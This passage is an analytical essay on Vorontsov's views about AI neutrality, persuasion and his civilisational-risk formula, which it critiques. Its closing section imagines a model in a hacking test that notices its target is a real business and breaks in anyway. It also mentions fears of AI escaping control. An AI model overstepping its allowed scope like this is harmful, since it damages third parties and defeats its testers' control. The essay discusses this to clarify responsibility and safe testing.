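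An "ocean of lies" may leave people with no settled belief, and a test of persuasion would not measure that effect. Researchers would have to ask people whether they still thought the truth could be known, as well as which side they took.

### Two rules for chatbots

Vorontsov told Sputnik that chatbots should follow two rules. A chatbot should not fuel human conflicts, so in a social dispute it should stay neutral and show the reasonable views of all parties. It should also not mislead people, so it should be able to quote, check facts, judge sources and recognise fakes. Most of these abilities come from his 2021 slides, where they were tools for examining what other people had written. He now wanted developers to build them into chatbots.

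To follow the neutrality rule, a chatbot would have to recognise that a question is disputed, find the positions people hold, decide which are reasonable and describe each one fairly. The topic model from Vorontsov's own research helps find the positions, because it can group opinions without being given the camps in advance. But it can't pick out the reasonable ones, because it groups sensible and absurd opinions in much the same way.

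Counting supporters doesn't show which positions a chatbot should present as reasonable. In the poll Vorontsov cited, about half of Russians said they believe the moon landings were faked, so a chatbot that relied on popularity would mislead people by presenting the hoax theory as reasonable. Experts can settle whether the landings happened, but they have less authority over whether a country should accept more immigrants. Many disputes involve both facts and values. People who disagree about whether a war is just usually also disagree about who fired on whom, and a chatbot has to settle some of those facts before it can say which positions are reasonable.

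Vorontsov did not say who should make these decisions. In practice developers do, and governments with politics as different as those of China and the United States increasingly tell them how. Detector Media cites a report in The Guardian that Chinese standards forbid AI systems to violate "socialist values" or undermine state power. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "preventing woke AI" in the federal government. The order, which uses Vorontsov's word, directs agencies to buy language models that are ideologically neutral.

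Vorontsov's rule would be hardest to follow in Russia. Since March 2022, spreading what the authorities consider false information about the armed forces has been a crime there, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. A chatbot that gave Russian users both the Ukrainian and the official Russian accounts of the war would follow his rule, but its developer could be prosecuted.

He also suggested using language models to reduce polarisation and destroy information bubbles. There is some evidence that this can work. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that short conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The model did this by answering the particular evidence that each person found convincing.

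But a chatbot that reduces polarisation has to change what people think, which a neutral one doesn't have to do. It would use much the same persuasive ability that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The goal is also easy to meet in bad ways, because polarisation falls as much when everyone comes to believe the government as when both camps move towards the evidence. A developer who took up Vorontsov's suggestion would need to measure whether people's beliefs had become more accurate, and there is no such measure for questions of value.

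### The "law of the preservation of civilization"

Vorontsov ended his remarks to Sputnik with a formula, which he said he would "venture" to state. The probability that a civilisation destroys itself is proportional to three quantities multiplied together: the energy it generates (E), its existentially dangerous technologies (T), and the people in it who will do anything for personal power and dominance (N). In symbols,

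P = k × E × T × N

where k is a constant that turns the product into a probability. Vorontsov gave no value for k, so the example below uses invented numbers and sets it at 0.001.

| Case | E | T | N | Product | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 5 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Half as many dangerous technologies | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Nobody will do anything for power | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
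| All three quantities doubled | 20 | 8 | 10 | 1,600 | 1.6 |

Halving any one factor halves the risk, and setting any one to zero removes it. The formula can't be a real law of probability, because it gives a 160% chance in the last row. Vorontsov didn't give units for the factors or a time period. A 20% chance of self-destruction would be an emergency over one year but quite reassuring over a million. It's also unclear how to count technologies, because an engineered virus and a hydrogen bomb hardly count as one each in the same sense.

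A mathematician could fix part of this by treating the product as a rate over a stated period and using P = 1 − e^(−kETN). The probability would then be about 0.18 at the starting point and about 0.80 in the last row, and it could never exceed 1. But the factors would be just as hard to measure, and the formula would still multiply them, which is doubtful for energy. Halving the world's electricity supply would probably do little to stop someone releasing a virus.

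As a rule of thumb, the formula implies that every new dangerous technology raises the risk, even if the number of power-hungry people stays the same, because technology is one of the factors. A developer with the best intentions can therefore make the world less safe, which the axe comparison misses. But the formula doesn't account for accidents. If N is zero, the risk is zero, although a laboratory with no power-hungry people can still let a virus escape.

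### Harm that nobody chose

Accidents are also the main problem for the claim that people create the risk. Suppose a company tests whether its model can break into computer systems. The testers tell the model that everything it can reach is a simulation, but a configuration error has left it connected to the internet. The model finds signs that one of its targets is a real business and breaks in anyway.

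Vorontsov's known remarks do not cover a case like this. His latest known talks date from October 2024, and no available remark from 2025 or 2026 shows whether he has changed his mind. But he could easily reply that people are at fault here, just as whoever made or maintained an axe is at fault if it flies off its handle. People built the model, told it to attack computer systems, gave it a false description of the situation and failed to check the connection.

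This is a sound view of responsibility, because a company that could blame its software would have less reason to be careful. It explains less well how the harm came about. Vorontsov said that risks come from how people use technology, but nobody in this example was using the model to attack a real business.

The false description doesn't explain everything either. A careful human tester who saw the same signs would have stopped to ask whether the target was real. If the model carries on, that is partly because it tends to put the task ahead of the evidence, a tendency its developers did not choose and may not have known about.

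Some of Vorontsov's colleagues see the machines themselves as the danger. Mikhail Piradov, a neurologist and vice-president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told a press conference in November 2026 that AI would lead to the end of humanity. According to the Moskva news agency, he thinks that if AI escapes society's control, algorithms that think faster than people will not need people. The imagined break-in is very different, because the model does its damage while carrying out a task people gave it.

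Asking the testers why they are running the test would not prevent the break-in, because they have a good reason, which is to find out what the model can do before someone misuses it. Vorontsov's less ambitious suggestion in the Scientific Russia interview, that every technology should have a guide to its safe operation, would be more useful. A guide to such tests could begin with checking that the simulation has no connection to the internet.
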